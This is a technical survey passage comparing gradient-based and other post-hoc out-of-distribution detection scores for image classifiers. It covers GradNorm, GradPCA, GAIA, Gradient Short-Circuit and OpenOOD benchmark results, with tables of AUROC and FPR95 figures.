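These gains over GradNorm are large, but they cannot be attributed to gradients because the score multiplies a feature measure by an output measure. The main comparisons also omit feature-projection scores such as ViM. Their only baseline that models ID features is Mahalanobis, which did very badly on ResNet-50 (87.43%). A fairer test would include a feature score that uses the same 10,000 images and subspace.

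### Reducing the gradient of the whole network

The gradients of earlier layers could contain new information, but they have very many entries. A ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, and distances between vectors that long are not very informative. In *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) compress the full gradient before using it. They differentiate the energy score, which needs no label, with respect to every weight, standardise the entries using ID data, and project the result onto a few directions.

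There are two ways to choose the directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the training gradients vary most. The other method needs less computation. It averages the gradients of each class and uses the averages as the directions. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, 200 PCA directions left out 8% of the length of a typical ID test gradient, but 87% of the length of an OOD gradient from SVHN.

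The remaining short vector can replace the feature vector in existing detectors, so Wu and colleagues could run the same detectors on features and on gradients. The table shows average FPR95 on the four ImageNet OOD sets. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the tenth-closest training example.

| Network | Best score on features | Best score on gradients | Nearest neighbours, features | Nearest neighbours, gradients |
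|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.70% | 23.03% | 56.30% | 43.43% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.11% | 43.16% | 86.50% | 65.32% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.47% | 37.96% | 88.86% | 70.00% |
| Vision Transformer | 29.17% | 23.75% | 60.43% | 56.25% |

Gradients outperform features in every row, which is the best evidence so far that deeper gradients can help. The nearest-neighbour columns give the cleaner comparison because the calculation is the same for both inputs. For the best gradient scores, Wu and colleagues also trained an extra linear classifier on the reduced gradients of labelled ID images. The corresponding feature scores use the network's original last layer, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

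The ResNet-50 result depends on an odd figure for the Places images. The best gradient score accepted 0.00% of them, with an AUROC of 100%, yet it accepted 45.34% of the SUN images, which show similar scenes. Many Places images contain ImageNet objects, so a detector that responds to content should not reject them all. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of a large difference in gradient space, but it could also come from a difference in how they prepared the images for that run. Without Places, the average FPR95 is 30.7% for gradients and 29.8% for features. The gains on MobileNet-v2 and the Vision Transformer are more convincing because they appear on all four OOD sets.

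The choice of directions also matters. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, nearest-neighbour detection had an FPR95 of 27.59% with features and 21.55% with 200 PCA directions, but 39.14% with the ten class averages. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that features sometimes work better, and they list the computation required as a limitation.

### GradPCA and the neural tangent kernel

Why should ID gradients lie along so few directions? Suppose that a training step on image x' moves the weights by η times the gradient of some output f(x'). To first order, the output for another image x changes by

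η · ∇f(x) · ∇f(x')

The inner product of two images' gradients is called the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much learning from one image changes the model's output on the other. In a well-trained classifier, it tends to be large for images of the same class and small for images of different classes, so the gradients of ID images cluster around roughly one direction per class.

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, build a detector on this pattern:

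1. Reduce the logits to a single output, such as the largest logit, and compute its gradient for each labelled training image.
2. Average the gradients within each class and subtract the overall mean.
3. Apply PCA to these C averages and keep enough directions for 99% of their variance.
4. For a test image, subtract the same mean from its gradient. The score is the share of the remaining length that lies inside the saved directions.

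PCA on millions of weights would require an impractically large matrix. Using class averages allows a much smaller matrix of their inner products, with one row and one column per class, that has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the large one. The score is a ratio, like the column that separated A and C from B and D, so a large gradient alone does not make an image look familiar.

Whether GradPCA needs a backward pass depends on the chosen weights. In the final linear layer, the gradient of the largest logit is just the feature vector h, placed in the row of the predicted class. GradPCA would then need only a forward pass. The default uses the last hidden layer instead. In a fully connected hidden layer, each gradient is the product of the layer's inputs a and a backward signal d, so the kernel for two images is

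(a · a') · (d · d')

The first factor compares activations, as a feature-based method would. The gradient adds the second factor, which compares how the later part of the network responds to changes in this layer.

Seleznova and colleagues also prove that an input is outside the ID data if its vector has a part outside the space spanned by the ID vectors, provided the mapping is continuous at that input. The converse does not hold, since OOD inputs may also fall inside that space. The theorem applies to feature vectors as well as gradients, so it does not show that gradients are better. Seleznova and colleagues argue that gradients are better because they have many more dimensions, which makes an accidental match less likely, and because the class pattern in the kernel appears more often than the corresponding pattern in features.

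The experiments include two PCA methods that use only features, Revisited PCA and the kernel-based CoRP. The table shows average AUROC. The pretrained networks were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection.

| Score | Source of the score | CIFAR-100, pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | gradients | 94.01% | 82.10% | 90.22% |
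| GradOrth | last-layer gradient | 92.89% | 66.08% | 90.34% |
| Projected gradients (Wu and colleagues) | gradients | 87.85% | 73.55% | 78.03% |
| CoRP | features | 95.38% | 78.77% | 78.65% |
| Revisited PCA | features | 92.57% | 74.89% | 87.36% |
| Energy | logits | 85.51% | 67.60% | 83.85% |

GradPCA beats both feature methods on the two ImageNet networks, but CoRP beats it on CIFAR-100. On the pretrained ImageNet network, GradPCA leads only in AUROC, and its FPR95 of 66.22% is worse than CoRP's 56.07% and Revisited PCA's 64.43%. Its advantage is consistency across networks more than a clear lead, and only part of that advantage can be credited to gradients, because GradPCA also uses class labels and the two feature methods do not.

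GradOrth's performance varies far more. It did very well on one ImageNet network, but on the pretrained ImageNet network its FPR95 was 95.88%, no better than an uninformative score.

Seleznova and colleagues name two main limits of GradPCA besides its need for labels. It applies only to classifiers, because it depends on the class pattern in the kernel, and it must store up to one gradient vector per class. A score can also use an ID subspace without weight gradients. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that the features of OOD images vary more outside the main ID directions, and builds a score by perturbing features there.

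### GAIA: gradients with respect to activations

Attribution methods explain a prediction by measuring how strongly each part of an image, or each activation inside the network, affects the predicted class. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, noticed that these explanations look disordered on OOD images and used this to build two scores. Both use the gradient of the output with respect to feature maps, the grids of activations (called channels) in convolutional layers. Both scores are higher for OOD images, so their sign must be reversed to match the convention used here.

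For each channel, GAIA-Z computes the share of positions where the gradient of the predicted class's logit is not zero. It then squares these shares, adds them over all the channels in the chosen layers and takes the square root. OOD images tend to have fewer zero gradients and so get a higher value.

The zeros come from ReLUs, which block the gradient wherever they output zero. An activation therefore has a zero gradient when every path from it to the logit is blocked. If only average pooling and a linear layer follow the last feature map, nothing blocks the gradient, and the number of zero gradients there is the same for every image. GAIA-Z therefore needs earlier feature maps, and it does not reduce to a formula in h and the softmax probabilities. But a forward pass shows which ReLUs are active, and counting the active units might capture much of the same information. Park and colleagues'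 NAN score uses such a count in one layer. Chen and colleagues do not include NAN in their main comparisons, so the gain cannot be credited to the gradient itself.

GAIA-A uses average gradients. For each channel it computes

|average inner gradient| / √|average output gradient|

and combines the channels in the same way as GAIA-Z. The inner gradient measures how the last feature map responds to an earlier one. The output gradient is that of the summed log probabilities of all classes with respect to the last feature map. This sum is GradNorm's KL divergence multiplied by −C, apart from a constant, so GAIA-A differentiates the same loss as GradNorm but with respect to activations. In terms of the feature vector h, the output gradient is

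Σ_j (1 − C · p_j) · w_j

which needs only the probabilities and the last-layer weights. The inner gradient has no comparable formula. On ImageNet, the output part alone had an AUROC of 84.46% and the inner part 84.62%, while the full score reached 91.90%. The backward pass through the earlier layers therefore adds useful information to this score, although a different forward-pass measure might add as much.

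The main ImageNet test used the same BiT network and OOD sets as GradNorm's:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 54.70% | 86.31% |
| GAIA-Z | 52.92% | 86.89% |
| GAIA-A | 37.42% | 91.90% |
| RankFeat (features) | 36.80% | 92.15% |
| ASH-B (features) | 32.18% | 93.43% |

GAIA-A improves greatly on GradNorm but not on the best feature-based scores. Chen and colleagues object that ASH depends on careful tuning, whereas GAIA has no numerical settings and needs no ID images. But GAIA still requires choosing which layers to use. The figures above use only the last block, which gave the best FPR95 on these test sets. Using all the blocks raises GAIA-A's FPR95 to 42.38%.

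The improvement is much larger on small images. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 3.26% for GAIA-Z and 26.36% for ASH, the best competing method. But GAIA-Z can fail on harder images. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it accepted 87.06% of TinyImageNet images, compared with 76.94% for MSP, but only 15.19% of the house numbers.

GAIA-Z is also sensitive to how the network was trained. In Seleznova and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 88.60% on a ResNet-34 trained from scratch but 63.97% on a pretrained ResNet. They suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities that such scores rely on.

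Chen and colleagues report worse performance on transformers and point out that attribution methods are rarely applied to them. Vision Transformers usually use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU whose gradient is almost never exactly zero, so GAIA-Z has few zeros to count.

### Gradient Short-Circuit: changing the features before scoring

Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, use a gradient to decide which features to remove. They assume that an OOD image owes its high confidence to a few features, while an ID image has support from many. Removing the most influential features should then lower the OOD image's score more. The method has four steps:

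1. Compute the features, the logits and the predicted class c.
2. Compute the gradient of logit c with respect to the features.
3. Set to zero the 5% of features with the largest absolute gradients.
4. Estimate the new logits from the gradients, without a second forward pass, and compute the energy score.

By default, the method works on the features that enter the last linear layer of a convolutional network. There, the gradient of logit c is simply the weight vector w_c. The features to remove are therefore the same for every image with the same predicted class, and anyone can list them in advance. The estimated logits are also exact, because the layer is linear:

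new f_j = f_j − (sum of W_ij · h_i over the removed features)

The method needs no backward pass. In this setting it is a rule for ignoring certain last-layer weights, and any gain comes from that rule.

The formula also doesn't match the method's motivation. A feature's contribution to the logit is its weight times its activation, but the method selects features by weight alone, so it can miss an unusually large activation with a moderate weight. It can also remove a feature with a large negative weight, and this removal raises the predicted class's logit.

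On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the method's average FPR95 over six OOD sets was 7.91%, compared with 13.92% for ConjNorm, which models feature density. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 23.15% and 28.27%, but Gu and colleagues report 25.75% in a later experiment for what should be the same setting. On ImageNet with a Vision Transformer, the method lowered FPR95 from ConjNorm's 36.97% to 33.62%.

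Gu and colleagues' ResNet-50 comparison is unreliable because its rows for MSP, ODIN, energy, ReAct, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours repeat the MobileNetV2 figures exactly. Behpour and colleagues list ReAct's FPR95 on a ResNet-50 as 24.20% for SUN and 33.85% for Places, both lower than Gradient Short-Circuit's 33.29% and 43.74%. Averaged over the four OOD sets, Gradient Short-Circuit's 24.9% is better than ReAct's 31.43% but worse than ASH-B's 22.73%. The networks may have been trained differently, so small differences mean little. Gu and colleagues name the fixed share of removed features as a limitation, especially for near-OOD images.

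### Computing time and memory

The table lists what each method requires on a network whose last layer is linear.

| Method | ID images for set-up | Backward pass per image | Main storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradOrth | 10 per class on ImageNet | not needed | directions in feature space |
| Wu and colleagues | 50,000 labelled images on ImageNet | through the whole network | up to 1,000 whole-network gradients |
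| GradPCA | the labelled training set | down to the chosen layer | up to C gradients of the chosen weights |
| GAIA | none | down to the earliest layer used | none |
| Gradient Short-Circuit | none | not needed | none |

In Gu and colleagues' tests, Gradient Short-Circuit took about twice as long to run as MSP because their implementation performs a backward pass. Using the last-layer weights directly would remove most of that extra time.

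Computing whole-network gradients unavoidably takes a lot of time and memory. Wu and colleagues needed 748 milliseconds for one image on a ResNet-50, of which the backward pass took 747. Storing 1,000 directions for 25.6 million weights takes about 102 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and they suggest dividing the directions among several GPUs. Finding 200 PCA directions for the smaller ResNet-18 took 14 hours, while computing the ten class averages took less than half a minute.

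Batching is also a problem for scores that use weight gradients, because a standard backward pass sums the gradients over all the images in a batch, and a detector needs them for each image. Activation gradients are already separate, so GAIA can process many images at once. Specialised code can also separate weight gradients, and Seleznova and colleagues' implementation of GradPCA processes more than 100 ImageNet images per second.

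The delay from extra passes still matters when a system has to respond quickly. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) give this as a reason to avoid detectors that use gradients to alter the input, such as ODIN and the more recent AdaSCALE. Their score measures how much a new feature vector would add to the diversity of the training features. It needs no backward pass, and it performs about as well with 1% of the training data as with all of it.

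## How the scores compare under one test protocol

Most of the results so far come from papers that used different networks, OOD images and tuning methods. Comparing scores within one paper is reasonable, but comparing them across papers can rank them incorrectly, even when the OOD set is the same. On Textures, Huang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 75.79% for energy and 81.07% for GradNorm, using a ResNetv2-101 and images resized to 480 by 480 pixels. On a standard ResNet-50, *TriScore* reports 88.70% for energy and 92.05% for GradNorm. GradNorm scores higher on both networks, but comparing its figure from the first paper with energy's from the second would put energy ahead by more than 7 points.

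The OOD sets also differ across papers. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. They also point out that some methods were tuned or even trained on the test images.

### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues' test platform, runs about forty detection methods on the same networks and images. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet), they trained a ResNet-18 three times for 100 epochs and averaged the results. For the full ImageNet-1K, they used a single publicly available ResNet-50, so those results include no estimate of the variation between training runs.

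| ID data | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | handwritten digits, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | the same four |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K collection. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the ID classes.

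If a score has settings, the platform tries a range of values and keeps those with the best AUROC on separate validation images. The OOD validation images for CIFAR come from 20 TinyImageNet classes that the test leaves out. For ImageNet, they are 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O. This prevents direct tuning on the test images, although the ImageNet validation images come from the same collection as one of the test sets. Scores with settings, such as ReAct, may therefore do slightly better here than they would in practice.

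Later papers do not always keep this part of the protocol. Pasarkar and Dieng use OpenOOD's test sets but use images of Gaussian noise to choose the methods' settings. This can change the results of any method except those, like MSP, that have no settings.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

Each cell gives the average AUROC on near-OOD sets, then on far-OOD sets, in per cent.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
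|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| ODIN | 82.87 / 87.96 | 80.27 / 91.71 | 74.75 / 89.47 |
| MaxLogit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 76.46 / 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 / 57.55 | 72.75 / 84.26 | 72.96 / 90.25 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |

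Energy's advantage over MSP largely disappears on near-OOD images. It leads by 4.2 points on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD sets but trails by 0.1 on the near-OOD sets. On CIFAR-100 it leads by 2.0 points on far-OOD (79.77% against 77.76%) and by 0.6 on near-OOD. The CIFAR-10 differences are about the size of the variation between training runs, but on ImageNet-200 near-OOD, Energy trails by 0.8 points, clearly more than that variation. A plausible reason for the weaker near-OOD results is that an image resembling the training classes produces features nearly as strong as an ID image's, so the size of the logits adds little information.

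On ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets, MSP, MaxLogit and energy are within 0.6 points of one another. Changing how the classifier is trained has a larger effect than choosing among these three scores. Training it on AugMix images, which blend several altered copies of each photograph, raised MSP by 1.5 points on those sets and ReAct by 2.6.

GradNorm beats energy only on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD sets, and only by 0.8 points. *TriScore* reports the results for that ResNet-50 on each set separately. GradNorm leads by about 3 points on iNaturalist and Textures, which were both in its original tests, but trails by 4 on OpenImage-O, which those tests did not include.

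Even this small lead depends on the metric. At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, GradNorm wrongly flags an average of 47.9% of ID images over the three far-OOD sets, compared with 38.4% for energy. On OpenImage-O alone, the rates are 68.46% for GradNorm and 38.08% for energy.

The rankings of ReAct, which clips large features, and ViM, which adds a measure of unusual features, also depend on the dataset. ViM is the best of the seven scores on CIFAR-10 and the worst on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets. ReAct is the best on ImageNet-1K but slightly worse than energy on CIFAR-10.

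Settings tuned on one dataset can fail on others. Wang and Xiao tested a rule that moves each feature vector towards a known class before scoring it. With settings chosen on ImageNet-1K, the rule raised AUROC by 1.14 points on held-out ImageNet-1K validation data but lowered it on all nine networks they tried for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

Published tables can also mislabel scores. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) lists "Mahalanobis" at 76.46% on near-OOD and 89.58% on far-OOD for the ImageNet-1K test. Apart from rounding, those are MaxLogit's figures. In OpenOOD, the Mahalanobis score reached only 55.44% and 74.25%.

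### GradNorm's collapse on CIFAR-10

GradNorm averaged 93.12% AUROC on CIFAR-10 in its original tests but is barely better than chance in OpenOOD. The two evaluations used different OOD sets, networks and training, and no experiment has changed these one at a time. Other results do rule out some explanations for the gap.

The choice of OOD sets cannot be the main reason GradNorm did worse in OpenOOD than in Huang and colleagues' test, because both tests include SVHN, Textures and Places365. Lee and colleagues, who used a ResNet-18 as OpenOOD does, also found GradNorm far weaker on SVHN than Huang and colleagues did.

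GradNorm's result varied by only about 1 point on near-OOD and 3 points on far-OOD across the three training runs, so an unlucky run is not the cause either. A coding error is possible but unlikely, since GradNorm scores 90.25% on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD sets on the same platform.

The size of the network is a more likely explanation. Despite the similar names, OpenOOD's ResNet-18 is much larger than Huang and colleagues' ResNet-20, with 512 features entering its last layer compared with 64. GradNorm also got worse on larger networks in the original tests. But size alone does not explain the difference, because the feature norm by itself worked well on the ResNet-18 that Park and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The details of training are therefore probably part of the explanation. Training the same ResNet-18 with each group's procedure and computing GradNorm on the same images would test this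 directly.

GradNorm multiplies a feature norm by an output term, and the feature norm must be the factor that fails here. With ten classes, the output term ranks images much as MSP does, and MSP reaches 88% to 91% on these networks. The problem does not show in the classifier's accuracy, which was 95%.

### Known objects in the OOD images

The ImageNet objects that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in many OOD images affect AUROC in a way that is easy to calculate, because AUROC is an average over the OOD images. If a share q of the images contains a known object, then

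AUROC = (1 − q) · AUROC on clean images + q · AUROC on contaminated images

A perfect detector would have an AUROC of 100% on the clean images and 50% on the contaminated ones, because it would treat contaminated images exactly like ID images. On Places, where the contaminated fraction q is 0.595, its overall AUROC would be 0.405 × 100% + 0.595 × 50%, or about 70%.

All the output scores in GradNorm's original test did better than that. On Places, MSP had 76.76%, energy 81.37% and GradNorm 84.82%. Even if GradNorm ranked every clean image correctly, it must have ranked the ID image above the contaminated one in at least 74% of pairs. The test therefore rewards a score for flagging images that contain a known object. Some of those objects are small or in the background, and a user might want a warning about them, but that is a different task from detecting new classes. The ranking on Places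 mixes the two tasks.

OpenOOD leaves Places out of its ImageNet tests but keeps Textures. If about a quarter of its Textures images show known objects, as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' sample, a flawless detector would score about 87%. ViM scored 97.97% on the ResNet-50. The next table uses separate results from *TriScore* to show how much the far-OOD ranking depends on Textures.

| Score on ResNet-50 | Far-OOD AUROC, all three sets | Without Textures |
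|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.2% | 86.6% |
| Energy | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| MaxLogit | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| GradNorm | 90.3% | 89.4% |
| ViM | 92.7% | 90.0% |
| ReAct | 93.7% | 94.1% |

Without Textures, GradNorm falls behind energy, and ViM's lead over energy shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.2. ReAct keeps its lead. Removing Textures also removes many legitimate OOD images, so these changes do not reflect contamination alone. Isolating the effect of contamination would require scoring Textures before and after cleaning, on the same network.

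Besides NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues published a cleaned collection of 2,715 images sampled from eleven older sets. They removed about 38% of the images they had sampled. *NegRefine* (2025), which presents a detector for networks that compare images with class names, uses this collection as one of its test sets. Liang, Hou and colleagues describe another cleaner set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 manually selected images from 637 classes.

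On NINCO, with the ResNet-50, MSP has an AUROC of 79.95%, energy 79.70% and GradNorm 74.02%. So energy has no near-OOD advantage over MSP even without SSB-hard, the other near-OOD set, which *NegRefine* lists among the sets that needed cleaning.

Besides contamination, some OOD test sets have obvious resizing artefacts that make their images easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues exclude the shrunken versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet, which date from the ODIN paper, for this reason, but many CIFAR comparisons still include them. Djurisic and colleagues test a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 on six older OOD sets, one of which is the shrunken LSUN scenes. Energy has an average false positive rate of 26.55% in their test, compared with 48.73% for MSP. This gain is far larger than any in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 results, but the artefacts may account for only part of the difference because the network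 differs too.

Zhang and colleagues also object to ImageNet-O, because its makers selected out-of-distribution images that receive high MSP scores from a ResNet-50. This selection puts MSP at a disadvantage, especially on that network.

### Newer networks and transformers

Zhang and colleagues found that transformers had no clear advantage over the ResNet-50 in detecting OOD images, though the team had expected one because transformers classify more accurately (about 81% against 76%). ReAct, one of the two best methods on the ResNet-50, performed much worse on transformers. The team suspects that the detection methods suit the convolutional networks on which researchers developed them.

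*TriScore* reports results for three other ImageNet networks under the same near-OOD and far-OOD grouping. RegNet is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers. Each cell gives near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC, each averaged over the datasets in that group.

| Score | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.6 / 91.7 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
| ODIN | 85.7 / 93.1 | 64.3 / 76.1 | 68.1 / 73.3 |
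| MaxLogit | 88.2 / 95.5 | 68.3 / 83.5 | 75.7 / 84.8 |
| Energy | 88.5 / 95.7 | 62.4 / 79.0 | 73.2 / 81.3 |
| GradNorm | 49.2 / 64.5 | 39.3 / 41.7 | 47.6 / 35.5 |
| ReAct | 77.0 / 90.2 | 69.3 / 85.7 | 75.6 / 88.2 |
| ViM | 83.9 / 96.6 | 77.0 / 92.8 | 75.2 / 93.2 |
| GEN | 89.2 / 96.5 | 76.3 / 91.3 | 79.0 / 91.0 |

Energy is better than MSP on RegNet, even on near-OOD images, and worse on both transformers. On the ViT, it trails MSP by 11 points on near-OOD images. The architecture may not be the only reason, because in tests by Shijo and colleagues, a different Swin Transformer had a lower FPR95 with energy than with MSP.

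GradNorm is below 50% in nine of the ten transformer tests (the exception is SSB-hard on Swin-T, at 50.36%), so OOD images usually got higher scores than in-distribution ones. Reversing the sign would help on these networks but ruin the score on the ResNet-50, and a user without OOD examples could not tell which sign to use. GradNorm is also at chance on RegNet's near-OOD sets, so the problem is not limited to transformers.

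GEN, which measures how the softmax probability spreads over the most probable classes, is the most consistent score in the table. It is the best of the eight scores on near-OOD data for two of the three networks and close behind ViM on the third. It uses no gradients or training images.

A second 2026 comparison, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, shows the same pattern in other convolutional networks. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested energy and ReAct on five ImageNet networks, using OpenOOD's five OOD sets. Their method, RAS, sorts an image's features by size and replaces each one with the average value at that rank among ID images. It then computes the logits and an output score from the new features. The table shows average AUROC.

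| Network | Energy | ReAct | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 87.15% | 86.55% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76% | 84.27% | 83.78% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.36% | 77.87% | 83.31% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.36% | 80.85% | 84.86% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.35% | 79.12% | 81.48% |

Although ConvNeXt is convolutional, energy does even worse on its larger version than on the ViT. After RAS, only the order of the feature values differs between images, so every image has the same feature norm. The large gain on ConvNeXt-B therefore suggests that differences in feature norm, which GradNorm relies on, mostly hinder detection on that model.

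Guglielmo and Masana trace another common failure to negative features. The features entering the last layer can be negative in eight of the ten accurate ImageNet networks they list. ASH-S, a version of ASH that rescales features by a ratio of sums, relies on these features being non-negative. Its AUROC was 89.68% on the ResNet-50 and 26.86% on ConvNeXt-B.

Zhang and colleagues also compared three classifiers with the same ViT-Base architecture. A linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, beat the ordinary ImageNet-trained classifier at both near-OOD and far-OOD detection. How a network learns its features can therefore affect detection even when the architecture is fixed.

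### Altered images of known classes

The tests so far use ordinary ImageNet photographs as ID data. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" test adds corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and newly collected photographs of the known classes, all of which a detector should accept as ID. For most methods, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K was more than 10 points lower in this test than in the standard one.

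This is one of GradNorm's better results, although its AUROC fell from 72.96% to 62.70% on near-OOD and from 90.25% to 83.49% on far-OOD. MSP fell further, from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD, so GradNorm overtook it on near-OOD. Corruption probably makes the classifier less certain, which lowers the MSP score directly but, with this many classes, has less effect on GradNorm's output term.

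Adversarial images also show known classes, but here the detector should flag them, because the attack has made the classifier's label wrong. *TriScore* tests ten kinds of attack. The attacker targets only the classifier and knows nothing about the detector. The table shows average AUROC for separating attacked ImageNet images from clean ones.

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
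| MSP | 59.64% | 61.40% | 58.43% | 59.99% |
| ODIN | 47.83% | 63.92% | 55.94% | 53.95% |
| MaxLogit | 54.79% | 69.28% | 59.32% | 59.69% |
| Energy | 54.60% | 70.29% | 59.57% | 59.40% |
| GradNorm | 51.51% | 47.04% | 53.13% | 48.55% |
| ReAct | 56.15% | 62.55% | 58.39% | 61.84% |
| ViM | 56.57% | 59.83% | 55.24% | 63.47% |
| TriScore | 62.11% | 72.04% | 63.11% | 65.91% |

Most of these results are too close to chance to protect a system. Results also differ widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On the ResNet-50, energy had an AUROC of 73.49% for an attack that changes the image in a single step and 44.33% for one that repeats many small steps. Repeated steps can probably push the wrong class's logit well above its normal level, which makes the attacked image look especially familiar.

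TriScore combines its adjusted energy score with two other measures. One estimates the smallest change in the features that would change the prediction, and the other checks whether the output stays the same when the image is flipped or cropped. TriScore has the best average AUROC on all four networks, but on ordinary OOD images, seven of the fifteen other methods in the comparison have a higher average over the four networks, including GEN, ViM and MaxLogit. TriScore also needs three forward and three backward passes per image, and an attacker who targets the detector itself can defeat it.

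### A change of subject matter

All these comparisons use everyday photographs. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) kept the network fixed and changed the subject matter. They tested CLIP, which matches images with class names, on 100 ImageNet classes and on microscope images of human tissue. For the tissue images, five tissue types were ID and others were OOD. The table shows AUROC.

| OOD images | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
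|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 87.9% | 98.5% | 93.1% |
| Textures | 94.6% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| Tissue, main collection | 29.9% | 43.6% | 79.6% |
| Tissue, other scanners and sites | 34.9% | 67.7% | 70.8% |
| Tissue, unrelated source | 40.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |

Energy is nearly perfect on the photographs and below chance on the main tissue collection. Mahalanobis, which did badly in OpenOOD's ImageNet tests, is the best of the three on tissue. Each test used only 250 ID and 250 OOD images, but the reversal is far too large to be sampling error.

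Wisell and Sekeh propose measuring each detector's AUROC on a small labelled sample from the place where the system will run, and ignoring any detector at or below 50%. On the main tissue collection, 50 labelled images were enough to rule out four failing detectors. Their full system, which also uses language models to choose which detectors to run on each image, reached 76.3%. Choosing detectors at random with the same reliability weights reached 76.6%, so the gain came from the labelled sample. However, the sample has to include OOD images, which most users of a post-hoc score don't have.
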